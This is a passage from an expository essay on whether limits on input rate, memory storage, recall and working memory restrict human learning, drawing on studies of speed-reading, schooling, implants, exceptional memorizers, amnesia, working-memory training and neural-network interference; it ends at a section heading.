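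Language may make up for much of the missing sensory input. A speaker can tell a blind child in a few dozen bits that the stove is red when it is hot, although the speaker learned this from a great many images. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer words than hearing people and still become fully intelligent. Patel is right about the number of words but leaves out when they arrive. The deaf children who got no full language in their early years had lasting trouble with grammar and probably with working memory. Zheng and Meister estimate that listening to speech provides about 13 bits per second, yet losing that input early in life can harm learning more than losing the billion bits per second from the eyes.

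### Reading and listening faster

People who can see and hear normally can try to take in language faster by speed-reading, which courses have promised to teach for decades. Rayner, Schotter and colleagues (2016) reviewed the evidence in *So Much to Read, So Little Time* and found a consistent trade-off between speed and comprehension. They thought it unlikely that an ordinary reader, who reads about 250 words a minute, could double or triple that speed and understand the text as well.

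One experiment compared trained speed readers, who covered about 700 words a minute, with untrained people who were skimming and with people reading normally. The normal readers understood the most. The speed readers grasped the gist of easy passages somewhat better than the skimmers did, but had no such advantage on difficult ones. They had mostly learned to skim well, which can help a student find the relevant page in a textbook but not understand it.

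Some apps flash words one at a time in the same spot so that the reader's eyes don't have to move. But eye movements take up no more than about a tenth of reading time, so by Amdahl's law, removing them entirely would make reading at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as fast. The apps also stop the reader from rereading a sentence she has misunderstood, which lowers comprehension. Rayner and colleagues conclude that the reliable way to read faster is to become better at the language, for example by learning more words.

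Recorded lectures leave more room to speed up learning. In *Learning in Double Time*, Murphy, Hoover and colleagues (2021) showed students at the University of California, Los Angeles, two short lectures at different speeds and asked 40 questions about them. Students averaged 26 correct answers at normal speed, 25 at both one and a half times and twice that speed, and 22 at two and a half times. Those who watched at double speed therefore learned almost as much in half the time.

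Later work is a little less favourable. Tharumalingam, Roberts and colleagues (2025) pooled 24 studies in *Increasing Video Lecture Playback Speed Can Impair Test Performance*. Test scores fell slightly at speeds up to one and a half times normal, and considerably more from double speed upwards. Most such experiments use short videos and test people soon afterwards, so they provide little evidence about whole courses watched at double speed, or about lectures so hard that students need to stop and think.

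Comprehension seems to suffer somewhere between 300 and 500 words a minute in both reading and listening, so the limit is probably in how fast people understand language. Zheng and Meister give 160 words a minute as the recommended pace for a presentation. Double speed is then 320 words a minute, not far above ordinary reading, and two and a half times is 400. A normal lecture runs well below the limit, so its slow pace does hold the student back, but she can speed up the video, which gains her a factor of two at best.

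### More schooling and better teaching

The best evidence that limited exposure limits learning comes from school. Children who stay in education longer have higher IQs, but that could be because brighter children stay longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people, using only studies that accounted for this in one of three ways.

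Some of the studies tested people's intelligence before their schooling diverged and adjusted for those scores. They found a gain of about one IQ point for each additional year of education. Others used laws that forced whole age groups to stay in school longer, and found about two points. The third kind compared children born a few days apart, on either side of the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a school year apart. These studies found about five points.

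The estimates vary widely, partly because the study designs cover different ages. The cut-off studies mostly test children while they are still at school, so some of the gain may fade later. Rindermann and colleagues note that gains from programmes to raise intelligence often do. The policy studies often tested people years later. Even two points a year is a lot if the gains add up over several years, but the data can't show whether they do.

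A higher IQ score need not mean higher general intelligence. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) tested this in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?*, with about 1,100 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and a range of tests at about 70. The explanation that best fitted the results was that education had directly improved particular skills, not the general ability that the tests have in common. If so, school improves many kinds of thinking, but not all of them equally. This is one study of one generation, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating these IQ gains as support for the intelligence claim.

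School also doesn't raise the amount of sensory input. A child who stays at home for a year receives just as many bits through her eyes and ears as one who goes to school. School changes the content of that input, its order and how much practice the child gets.

Tutoring supports the same interpretation. In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported short experiments in which the average tutored pupil did better than about 98 percent of pupils in an ordinary class. Nobody has matched that on a large scale. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2020) pooled 96 randomized trials in *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 64th percentile. That is still a large effect for education. A tutor finds out what the pupil has misunderstood, explains that part and lets the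 pupil try again, all without speaking faster than a classroom teacher.

In *An Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) measured how much students improve with each attempt at a skill. They analysed 1.3 million student answers from educational software for mathematics, science and languages, from primary school to university. The software divided each subject into small skills, such as finding the area of a triangle, and recorded every attempt at each one. After an initial lesson or reading, students typically answered about 65 percent correctly. They improved by about 2.5 percentage points per attempt and needed around seven attempts to reach 80 percent.

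The students started at very different levels but gained surprisingly similar amounts per attempt. So a student who is behind may have had fewer chances to practise, in or out of school, and more practice could close much of the gap. If so, the number of good practice opportunities limits how fast people acquire knowledge and skills.

The finding has limits. The software gave immediate feedback and hints, and students may differ more when they learn from a textbook alone. The statistical model also pulls each student's estimated rate towards the average, which can hide some real differences. Finally, the students practised small, well-defined skills. The student from the biology example might master the rule about surfaces and volumes after seven attempts and still not think of it when someone asks her about crushed ice.

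Seven attempts at a problem involve very little data. If a learner spends two minutes on each and uses ten bits per second throughout, she takes in at most 8,400 bits. Her eyes could deliver that in less than a hundred-thousandth of a second. Exposure limits her in that she needs the right problems and someone to correct her answers.

### Implants and the "bandwidth problem"

Elon Musk, the founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, argues that people need a faster connection to computers to keep up with AI. "We have a bandwidth problem," he said in 2018, complaining that fingers were too slow to communicate with. He was talking about output, but a high-bandwidth connection would presumably also carry information into the brain.

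Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second whatever the hardware. They write that he could just as well use a telephone, because engineers designed its data rate for human speech. They consider the sense of a rich inner life struggling to get out an illusion. In their explanation, a person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so she feels as though she could have them all at once.

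Zheng and Meister also doubt the value of many medical implants. In one kind of blindness, the light-sensitive cells die but the optic nerve survives, and surgeons have tried to restore vision by stimulating the remaining cells in the eye with signals from a camera. When they wrote, all the patients they knew of were still legally blind and the main companies had given up. They recommended software that describes the scene aloud. A newer chip, PRIMA, has since done better. It has only 378 pixels, but in a 2025 trial, 26 of the 32 patients who completed a year could read noticeably more letters on an eye chart. This doesn't contradict the ten-bit estimate, because the chip restored a small amount of useful input to people who had lost it.

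Implants that carry information out of the brain have been getting faster. Zheng and Meister cite one that turned imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another that decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute. By their count of one bit per character, the speech implant reached about five bits per second, half the rate of their expert typist. In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first user, Noland Arbaugh, had reached 8 bits per second when moving a cursor. These figures come from different tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, but all are below or close to what healthy people manage with their hands and voices.

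Angle, the implant developer from Paradromics, replies more carefully than Musk. He accepts that even a perfect implant could send everything a person wants to do through a 100-bit-per-second modem from 1959, but says the implant still has to record the brain in detail to find those few bits. He compares it to a speed camera, which needs a sharp image to read the few characters on a number plate. In 2025 Paradromics reported more than 200 bits per second from its device in sheep. The device used the animals' brain activity to identify which tones they had heard. That rate measures how well the electrodes read a sensory area, not how fast a sheep can think.

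Angle's other argument is about experience. A paralysed person may want to move a robotic arm herself rather than tell it to fetch a drink, and a blind person may want to see her children's faces rather than hear them described. Both need far more than ten bits per second. These are good reasons to build better implants, but they have nothing to do with faster learning. To speed up learning, an implant would have to deliver knowledge in a form the brain could use without first working through it at reading or listening speed, and nobody knows what that form would be.

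## How much can people remember, and does better recall make them more intelligent?

If faster input would help a learner so little, forgetting may be the bigger obstacle. The biology student may forget most of a chapter within months and then have to relearn it or manage without it. She might forget because her brain lacks room, because the information has decayed, or because she still has it but can't recall it. More storage would help only in the first case.

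A better memory also would not necessarily make her better at unfamiliar problems. Some evidence on this comes from people whose memories are exceptional, highly trained or badly damaged.

### Four estimates of human storage

Researchers have estimated the capacity of human memory using the brain's physical structure, the rate at which people take in information, memory experiments, and the amount of information needed to know a language. A byte is eight bits.

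| Basis of the estimate | Bits | Bytes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | 500 trillion | about 60 terabytes | The most the brain's connections could hold |
| Intake over 100 years | 30 billion | under 4 gigabytes | The most a person could take in at ten bits per second |
| Memory experiments | about 1 billion | about 125 megabytes | What people retain in tests, scaled up to a lifetime |
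| Knowledge of English | 12.5 million | 1.5 megabytes | What an adult speaker has learned about the language |

Zheng and Meister get the highest figure by multiplying about 100 trillion synapses by five bits each, which corresponds to 32 distinguishable strengths. They round the result down to 50 terabytes and consider even that a vast overestimate, because many combinations of strengths would not make a working brain. The calculation also relies on the standard view that the brain keeps memories in its synapses, and Cook lists evidence against that view. For example, fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid an odour still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis.

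Their second figure is for somebody who takes in 10 bits per second, day and night, for a century and forgets nothing. It leaves out anything the brain learns from input that never reaches deliberate behaviour. But even at 50 bits per second, the top of the range for deliberate tasks, the total would be about 20 gigabytes, and the synapses could hold thousands of times more.

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer tried to measure what people actually keep. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains the method. Landauer compared the test scores of people who had read, seen or heard some material with those of people who had not, and attributed the difference to memory. Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, works through one of the experiments, in which readers guessed words missing from a passage. They got 48 percent right if the passage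 was new to them and 63 percent if they had read it before. Landauer calculated what they had retained as

log₂(63/48) ≈ 0.4 bits per word.

At the speed these people read, that was equivalent to remembering 1.2 bits per second. The rate was 2.3 bits per second for pictures, and also around two for music, sentences and nonsense syllables. At two bits per second over 70 years of waking life, a person would remember about a billion bits, after allowing for forgetting.

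Smith objects that the share of correct guesses is a poor measure of information. Suppose half the missing words are obvious and each of the others could be any of 64 equally likely words. Readers will then guess about half of all the missing words correctly. Landauer's method would give one bit per word, but the true average is three bits. Smith's rough correction raises the lifetime total to ten billion bits. Neither lifetime total includes skills such as riding a bicycle, which Landauer did not measure.

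The smallest figure covers only knowledge of language. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, assumed that an adult knows 40,000 English words and idioms. They allowed each one about 10 bits for its sound, 2 for how common it is and 300 for its meaning. Grammar added fewer than 700 bits. The total could be from 0.8 million to 41 million bits, mainly because there is no accepted theory of what a meaning consists of.

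A best guess of how much information people learn in acquiring a language works out to about 1,900 bits a day over 18 years. At ten bits per second, a child could take that in in just over three minutes. Children hear speech for much longer than that every day, yet they still need years to learn a language. Working out what words mean from ambiguous examples probably takes most of the time.

One report, if true, would raise these estimates greatly. The woman who in 1970 could apparently memorize patterns of 10,000 random dots also seemed to memorize patterns of a million. Smith calculates that if she could have kept storing such patterns for 50 years, her memory would have held ten trillion bits. But the shapes hidden in the patterns were very simple, such as a letter T, so she might have needed to remember only one dot in a hundred.

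The estimates measure different things, so they don't have to agree. None suggests that people run out of room for memories, and Finley writes that only the amount a person can encode in a lifetime seems to limit long-term memory. Giving the student's brain more storage would therefore do little for her.

### Recognizing more than one can recall

People store far more than they can bring to mind. In *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, Standing (1973) showed five students 10,000 photographs over five days, for five seconds each. The students then looked at pairs of photographs, one old and one new, and chose the one that seemed more familiar. They were right 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, so Standing estimated that they had retained about 6,600 of the pictures. The share they retained fell as the number of pictures grew, but the total kept rising.

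In another of Standing's experiments, ten students saw 200 photographs and then had 40 minutes to describe as many as they could. They described about 52. When they took a recognition test straight afterwards, they appeared to have retained about 175, so they had some memory of more than 120 pictures they had failed to recall. With printed words, they recalled about 25 and recognized about 135.

A person can pass such a test without remembering much about each picture. To choose between a wedding and a beach, she only needs to remember that she saw a wedding. Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008) made the choices harder in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*. They showed 14 people 2,500 objects for three seconds each. They then tested them by pairing an object they had seen with one of a new kind, a different example of the same kind, or the same object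 in another state or pose. People chose correctly 92, 88 and 87 percent of the time, respectively, so they had stored a good deal of detail.

Brady and colleagues calculate that this performance requires at least 17.8 bits per object. That is the length of the label a memory system would need to tell so many objects apart, not the amount of visual detail in each memory. By this count, people stored about six bits per second of viewing, which is within the normal range for deliberate tasks.

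Such large memories also depend on meaning, according to research by Shoval, Gronau and Makovski described in the Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful*. In *Conceptual Distinctiveness Supports Detailed Visual Long-Term Memory for Real-World Objects*, Konkle, Brady and colleagues found that people who had seen 16 examples of the same kind of object still chose correctly 82 percent of the time, but they did worse the more examples they had seen. Similar memories seem to interfere with each other long before the brain is full.

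A recognition test makes remembering easy because it shows people the thing they are trying to remember. The exam question about crushed ice doesn't show the student what she needs to remember, so better retrieval would help her more than better storage.

### People who forget very little

In 2006 researchers described a woman they called AJ, who could say what she had done on almost any date since her early teens. She called her memory "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". Talbot, Convertino and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, reviewed 20 studies of people like her. Researchers have identified almost a hundred such people, who don't use memory techniques and remember trivial days as well as important ones.

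People with highly superior autobiographical memory are better than others at keeping memories, but not at forming them. LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, asked these people and a comparison group about events from one week, one month, one year and ten years earlier. Both groups recalled the same number of events from the previous week, but the exceptional group recalled more at the longer delays. These people are therefore close to a natural experiment in which intake is normal and forgetting almost stops.

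People who remember their own lives in exceptional detail show no sign of exceptional intelligence, though we would expect it if forgetting were the main limit on intelligence. Talbot and colleagues describe the ability as limited to autobiographical memory. AJ, who has this ability, had been an ordinary student who found it hard to memorize her lessons.

A similar memory for facts could still help, since remembering what one ate on a certain Tuesday is of little use in learning biology. The studies are also small, with at most 33 people in each. Many of the participants have obsessive tendencies, and in one study their symptom scores were indistinguishable from those of patients with obsessive–compulsive disorder. They may remember their days so well partly because they keep going over them.

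Solomon Shereshevsky, whom the Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied for decades, had a broader gift. According to Smith, he could repeat apparently endless lists of words, numbers or nonsense syllables, forwards or backwards, even years later. The items had to come slowly, one every three or four seconds. If each was one of a million possible nonsense words, he took in 20 bits per item, or between five and seven bits per second, which is not exceptionally fast.

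*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* collects accounts of Shereshevsky's difficulties. He struggled with figurative language and had trouble recognizing faces, because he remembered exactly how a face had looked, and it looked different the next time he saw it. The word "restaurant" brought to mind an entrance, customers and an orchestra tuning up. It isn't clear that his memory caused these problems. He also had synaesthesia, in which one sense triggers impressions in another, and this may have filled his mind with images whatever his memory was like.

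The same essay discusses savants, people with an extraordinary skill alongside a serious disability. Kim Peek, the best-known example, reportedly memorized every book his parents read to him before he was two, but as an adult he couldn't explain many common proverbs. Among about a hundred well-described savants, the highest IQ was 114.

That figure is weak evidence about how memory and intelligence are related in general, because researchers use the word "savant" for people whose talent stands out against a disability. When someone is brilliant and also has a superb memory, as the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly did, people call him a genius instead. Peek also had a severely abnormal brain, which could explain both his gift and his difficulties. But his case does show that a person can recall a vast amount of text and still be poor at abstract reasoning.

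Standing came across the opposite case in R, a gifted mathematician who had the worst memory of several hundred people tested. After seeing 1,000 photographs, R retained about 250, while typical participants retained 770. R also did poorly with words and reported almost no mental imagery, even when working on topology, a branch of mathematics in which most people rely on pictures. The case shows that a person can reason very well with an unusually poor memory for most things. It does not show that memory is irrelevant to reasoning, because R presumably remembered mathematics well enough to practise it.

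### Training the memory

It is hard to tell what causes what in people who have always been unusual. Training studies avoid some of this problem because researchers can test the same person before and after. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes an undergraduate of average ability, known as SF, who practised recalling random digits. He heard one digit per second and had to repeat them in order. He managed about seven at first, and 79 after more than 200 hours of practice over a year and a half.

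SF was a keen runner and learned to turn groups of digits into race times. He would remember 3492, for instance, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When the digits didn't make a plausible time, he used ages or dates. He then arranged these groups into larger ones so he could recall them in order. But when the researchers switched to letters, his span fell to about six. He had a system for storing digits in long-term memory, and his working memory was no bigger than before.

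Memory athletes also rely on a system, usually imagining a walk along a familiar route. *Routes to Remembering* (Maguire, Valentine and colleagues, 2003) compared ten outstanding memorizers with ordinary people. The memorizers, nearly all of whom used this method, did not have exceptional intellectual ability. The study was small, but if memory training raised general intelligence substantially, a group like this should have stood out.

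Even trained memorizers take in information slowly. Rajan Mahadevan, who recited 31,811 digits of pi from memory, took between 1.5 and 5.8 seconds per digit to memorize tables of random digits, which Smith converts to 0.6 to 2.2 bits per second. Ordinary people were four to five times slower.

Even memorizing a large body of useful text may not make someone a better scholar. Smith describes the Shass Pollak, a group of mostly Polish Jews who knew the Babylonian Talmud so well that they could name the word at a given place on any of its 5,422 pages. The psychologist George Stratton collected accounts of them in 1917, and one witness told him that none had become a prominent scholar. This is only an anecdote, but their skill was knowing where words appear on a page, while a scholar has to know what the words mean and how they bear on a question.

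### Learning with a damaged memory

Losing most of the ability to form new memories does not always lower a person's measured intelligence. In 1953 a surgeon treated the severe epilepsy of Henry Molaison, long known as H.M., by removing parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories of events. Afterwards Molaison could form hardly any lasting memories of new facts or events. But Scoville and Milner reported in 1957 that his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation.

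Molaison could therefore still reason about a problem in front of him, as long as he kept track of it. He could also learn some skills. Over several days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, without remembering that he had done it before. But he was 27 when he had the operation and could draw on what he had learned before it. His case therefore shows that an adult can keep his intelligence without forming new memories, but not that a child could develop intelligence that way.

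*Differential Effects of Early Hippocampal Pathology on Episodic and Semantic Memory* (Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and colleagues, 1997) describes three young people who had suffered damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, one at birth, one at age four and one at age nine. None of them could reliably say what they had done that day or find their way around familiar places. Yet all three had attended mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range.

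These three children forgot the events of their days but learned their lessons reasonably well, whereas AJ remembered nearly every day of her life and found schoolwork hard to memorize. Remembering events and building up knowledge must therefore depend on partly different processes. A normal education still requires some long-term memory, and the children could store facts, possibly because the areas around the hippocampus were largely intact.

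### Working memory and general intelligence

Long-term recall and general intelligence can differ widely in the same person, but working memory is much more closely connected with intelligence. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that tested both in the same people. In 1990 Kyllonen and Christal reported correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between working memory and reasoning, on a scale where 0 means that two abilities are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. They concluded that reasoning ability was little more than working memory capacity.

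Later estimates vary more. A meta-analysis of 86 samples found an average correlation of 0.48, but other researchers reanalysed the same data with different methods and got 0.85. Another meta-analysis included only studies that combined several tests of each ability to reduce measurement error, and found 0.72. Some of these figures are probably too high because the tests overlap. In several of Kyllonen and Christal's samples, for example, both the reasoning tests and the working memory tests included arithmetic, so people who were good at arithmetic did well on both.

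The ability to work with information apparently matters more than the ability to hold it. Repeating digits backwards is almost twice as closely related to intelligence as repeating them forwards. The student has to work with information when she compares a block of ice with a pile of fragments while keeping the rule about surfaces in mind.

Correlations can't show whether a larger working memory makes people reason better, because something else, such as motivation, could raise scores on tests of both. Hagemann and colleagues therefore did an experiment in which 60 people solved difficult pattern puzzles while doing one of four other tasks. A task that occupied the part of working memory that directs attention lowered their scores on the puzzles. The differences between the four tasks accounted for 15 percent of the variation in puzzle scores, compared with 40 percent of the variation in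 scores when people did the same tasks during tests of working memory itself. So reasoning depends on working memory, but also on other things.

One way to test whether better working memory makes people more intelligent is to train it. A well-known study by Jaeggi and colleagues (2008) did this with an exercise called dual n-back. In its usual form, people see a square move around a grid while they hear a series of letters, and have to notice when the position or the letter matches the one a certain number of steps back. People who trained for between 8 and 19 days did better on an intelligence test than people who had not trained, and those who trained for longer gained more.

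Careful attempts to repeat the result failed. In one, people got 44 percent better at the exercise over 20 days but no better at the reasoning test. In another, participants' scores fell slightly on six of eight measures of fluid intelligence.

In 2016, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme combined 87 studies of working memory training. The trained groups improved by about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks very similar to the ones they had practised, by about 0.3 on other working memory tasks, and by less than 0.1 on reasoning, reading comprehension and arithmetic.

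Later reviews broadly agree. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, conclude that the overall effect on abilities unlike the trained ones is zero. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* combines six meta-analyses and finds only a small improvement even in working memory. In one exception, *Far-Transfer Effects of Strategy-Based Working Memory Training*, Chan, Mueller and Masson (2019) taught memory strategies to children aged six to nine, who then did better than a control group on a new problem-solving task. But the experiment had only 64 children in four groups, too few to outweigh the rest of the evidence.

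Working memory is important to reasoning, but training it does little to improve reasoning, probably mainly because the training hardly enlarges working memory. *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?* suggests that people may learn strategies that suit only certain tasks, just as SF's method of remembering digits as race times did not help him remember letters. The programmes were also short, with only about ten to twelve hours of practice in the two failed replications.

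If working memory and reasoning correlate at 0.7, and the whole correlation exists because working memory improves reasoning, then raising working memory by 0.3 standard deviations would raise reasoning by only about 0.2, or three IQ points. The trials found a gain of less than 0.1 (1.5 points). The shortfall suggests that some of the correlation has other causes, or that part of the gain in working memory was really a gain in strategy.

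The trials are good evidence against brain-training programmes, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if someone could hold eight chunks in mind instead of four, because nobody has managed to produce such an increase. Of all the changes to human memory, this one is the strongest candidate for raising general intelligence.

### What better recall does for a learner

Better long-term recall can make up for a small working memory within a field. Chase and Simon (1973) showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did hardly better than the beginner. Masters have learned thousands of typical arrangements and remember each one as a single chunk. This lets them think about a whole position, while a beginner has to keep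 track of separate pieces.

The student's knowledge of surfaces and volumes helps her in the same way. Besides knowing more, she can now solve problems in biology and physics that used to be too complicated for her. But as with SF's digits, the advantage is limited to problems that fit what she has stored, just as a chess master's knowledge of chess doesn't help with a problem about crushed ice.

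Brady and colleagues also mention that storing a lot of detail may let people form general ideas later from everything they have seen, without having to decide in advance what will matter. Someone who remembers many particular cases of melting and cooling might notice years later what they have in common. Memory for detail would then help abstraction, contrary to what Shereshevsky's difficulties seem to suggest.

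Better evidence comes from spaced practice, which means studying something in several sessions over time instead of all at once. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 317 experiments and found that people usually remembered more when they spread out their study. Spacing requires no extra study time. The student could split the same two hours on the chapter into four sessions over a month and remember more of it at the end of the year.

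Spacing also seems to improve understanding. Kapler, Weston and Wiseheart (2015), in *Spacing in a Simulated Undergraduate Classroom*, had students review a lecture either one day or eight days after hearing it. Five weeks after the review, those who had waited eight days did better on factual questions and on questions that required them to apply what they had learned. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that in research on spaced repetition, better memorization tends to go with better generalization.

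Adults also don't have to forget what they learned at school. According to AFT's *Ask the Cognitive Scientist*, a column for American teachers, people who learn more in a course still remember more of it years later, and reviewing the material preserves their memory of it. The studies that found rapid forgetting mostly tested people who had never looked at the subject again. So people can already get part of the benefit of a perfect memory by reviewing what they learned.

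The most relevant result for the question about crushed ice comes from mathematics. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, Rohrer, Dedrick and colleagues (2020) studied 54 classes of American seventh-graders. Half the classes got worksheets that mixed several kinds of problem, while the other half mostly practised one kind at a time. On a surprise test a month after a final review, the classes with mixed worksheets scored 61 percent and the others 38 percent. Mixing the problems spaced out the practice on each kind, but it also meant that students had to work out which method to use for each problem. Students who practise one kind at a time already know which method to use, so they never learn to choose it, as they would have to do to answer the question about the ice.

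## Can a limited memory help a learner?

The seventh-graders who practised mixed problems did better than those who practised one kind at a time, so the order and pace of learning matter as well as the amount. Some researchers argue that slow learning, forgetting and a narrow working memory are useful in themselves. If they are right, a student with unlimited memory might be a worse learner. The strongest case is for slow learning, and it starts from a problem researchers found in artificial neural networks.

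### How a new fact can damage old ones

A tiny network could predict whether a bird can fly by adding the strengths of two connections, one shared by all birds and one specific to that kind of bird. A total of 1 means the bird flies, and 0 means it doesn't. After training on eight birds that all fly, the shared connection has a strength of 1 and the individual ones are at 0. The network correctly predicts that robins fly, but it also predicts that penguins fly because its training didn't include penguins.

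Now someone teaches it that they don't. Its prediction is too high by 1. The usual training method adjusts both connections that contributed to the error by the same amount, so to correct the error in one step, it lowers each by 0.5. The total for penguins is now 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, as it should be. But the total for robins, and for every other bird, has also dropped from 1 to 0.5.

Smaller steps solve this only if lessons on the other birds come between the penguin lessons, because the other birds push the shared connection back up while the penguin connection keeps falling. With penguins alone, the two connections still end up at 0.5 and −0.5, even after a hundred tiny steps. If each lesson changes a connection by 5 percent of the error and the lessons go round all nine birds in turn, the shared connection ends up at 0.9, the penguin's at −0.9 and the others at 0.1, which makes all nine predictions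 right. But it takes about 40 rounds, or more than 350 lessons, to bring the total for penguins below 0.1.

Real networks have the same problem, which researchers call catastrophic interference. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. It forgot the first set of sums almost as soon as it started on the second. People also confuse old and new material, but much less. When they learn a list of word pairs and then a second list that pairs the same words with different ones, they can still recall about half of the first list.

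### A fast store and a slow one

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly used a larger network, and the same example of the penguin, to explain why the brain has two memory systems. According to their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores a new experience at once. It uses largely separate groups of neurons for different experiences, so the memories hardly interfere with each other. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, builds up general knowledge in small steps. During rest and sleep the hippocampus replays recent experiences, and the cortex learns from them, mixed with what it already knows. The theory describes consolidation, the slow process by which the brain makes new memories lasting and fits them into existing knowledge.

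Experiments on rats support several parts of the theory. Matthew Wilson and McNaughton (1994) found that hippocampal cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. When Girardeau and colleagues (2009) interrupted the bursts of activity in which most of this replay happens, rats learned a maze more slowly. Kim and Fanselow (1992) taught rats to fear a place and then damaged the hippocampus. Rats operated on a day later lost the fear, but those operated on four weeks later kept much of it, presumably because the memory no longer depended on the hippocampus.

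If the theory is right, the pace of consolidation could limit learning even if intake and recall were perfect. A student with an implant that loaded a whole textbook could recite it the same evening. But her cortex would still have to integrate the contents with what she already knows, and it couldn't make larger changes at once without damaging older knowledge. An implant that replayed the material more often might help, but it would be a different device from one designed for faster input or perfect recall.

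The pace of consolidation isn't fixed, however. Tse and colleagues (2007) spent weeks teaching rats which flavour of food was buried at which spot in an arena. After that, the rats could learn new pairs of flavour and place in a single trial, and within 48 hours the new memories could survive damage to the hippocampus. Similarly, if the tiny network is shown a ninth bird that does fly, its prediction is already right and nothing has to change. Consolidation is probably slowest for ideas that contradict what a learner already believes, so the limit matters most for a beginner or someone who has to unlearn a mistake.

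### Does forgetting keep knowledge useful?

In *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (2017), the neuroscientists Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argue that the purpose of memory is to support good decisions, which doesn't require a complete record of the past. In their view, forgetting helps by removing outdated information and preventing overfitting. A learner overfits when it matches the accidental details of past examples so closely that it gets worse at predicting new ones.

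Suppose an animal has found food under a certain tree on 80 of the last 100 days. Then the tree starts to fail, and the animal finds food there on only two of the next ten days. If it averages everything it remembers, it will expect food on 75 percent of days (82/110). If it remembers only the last ten days, it will expect food on 20 percent of days, which is much closer to the truth. Epp and colleagues (2016) found a similar effect in mice. When they increased the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus, the mice forgot more of what they had learned and more easily learned something that conflicted with it.

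A 2014 study by Richards, Frankland and colleagues also provides some evidence about overfitting. Mice searched a pool for a platform whose position varied from day to day. Their search paths matched the overall pattern of positions better a month after training than a day after it. But consolidation could have produced this change without forgetting.

These results show that a learner should give old or accidental details less weight, but not that it should lose them. An animal with a perfect, dated record could base its guess on the last ten days and go back to the older figures if the tree recovered. When a brain can't easily search and weigh everything it has stored, forgetting is a low-effort way to get part of the same benefit. The cases of people with exceptional memories, such as AJ and Shereshevsky, don't clearly show that forgetting too little harms reasoning.

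A learner can also remember examples while learning the rule behind them. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave 530 people and a set of transformer networks a task that they could solve by memorizing past cases or by learning a rule that also worked for new ones. In both people and networks, repeated examples encouraged memorization and varied examples encouraged rule learning. When the mix of repeated and varied examples was balanced, people and networks could memorize cases and learn the rule together.

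Poor memory might also be a side effect of good generalization. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* speculates that the brain is a vastly oversized network that learns from little data in very large steps. Such a network would perform badly for a long time and memorize little, but would end up with more general solutions. The large steps are hard to reconcile with the small ones that McClelland and colleagues attribute to the cortex, and the essay gives the idea a confidence rating of "unlikely". If the idea were true, better recall would not by itself harm people's ability to generalize, because that ability would not come from forgetting.

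### Does a narrow working memory protect long-term memory?

Cognitive load theory, an influential theory of teaching, includes a similar argument about working memory. Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues (2018), in *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, call it the narrow limits of change principle. When nobody can tell a learner the answer, she has to try possibilities and keep whatever works. Four new elements can go in 24 orders, but ten can go in more than 3.6 million. If she handles only a few elements at a time, she can test the possibilities and avoid large, untested changes to her long-term memory.

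The argument has some weak points. A student who could hold ten elements in mind wouldn't have to try all 3.6 million orders, and could still work on four at a time if that worked better. Long-term memory already has some protection if the cortex learns in small steps. According to the theory, the limit also applies only to new information, and an expert can bring a large body of organized knowledge into working memory at once, apparently without harm.

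Classroom experiments show more clearly how the limit hinders learning than how it helps. People usually remember more if they take a quiz than if they reread the material, and Chen and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that put the average advantage at about half a standard deviation. But the advantage can disappear or reverse when the material has many parts that a learner has to consider together. Primary school pupils learning to read a bus timetable did better if they studied a second worked example than if they tried to solve a problem themselves. Solving the problem probably took up working memory they needed to understand the timetable.

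The argument that a limited memory helps learners remains untested, because nobody has managed to enlarge a person's working memory much. But people with larger working memories tend to reason better, which counts against the argument.

### The dispute over starting small

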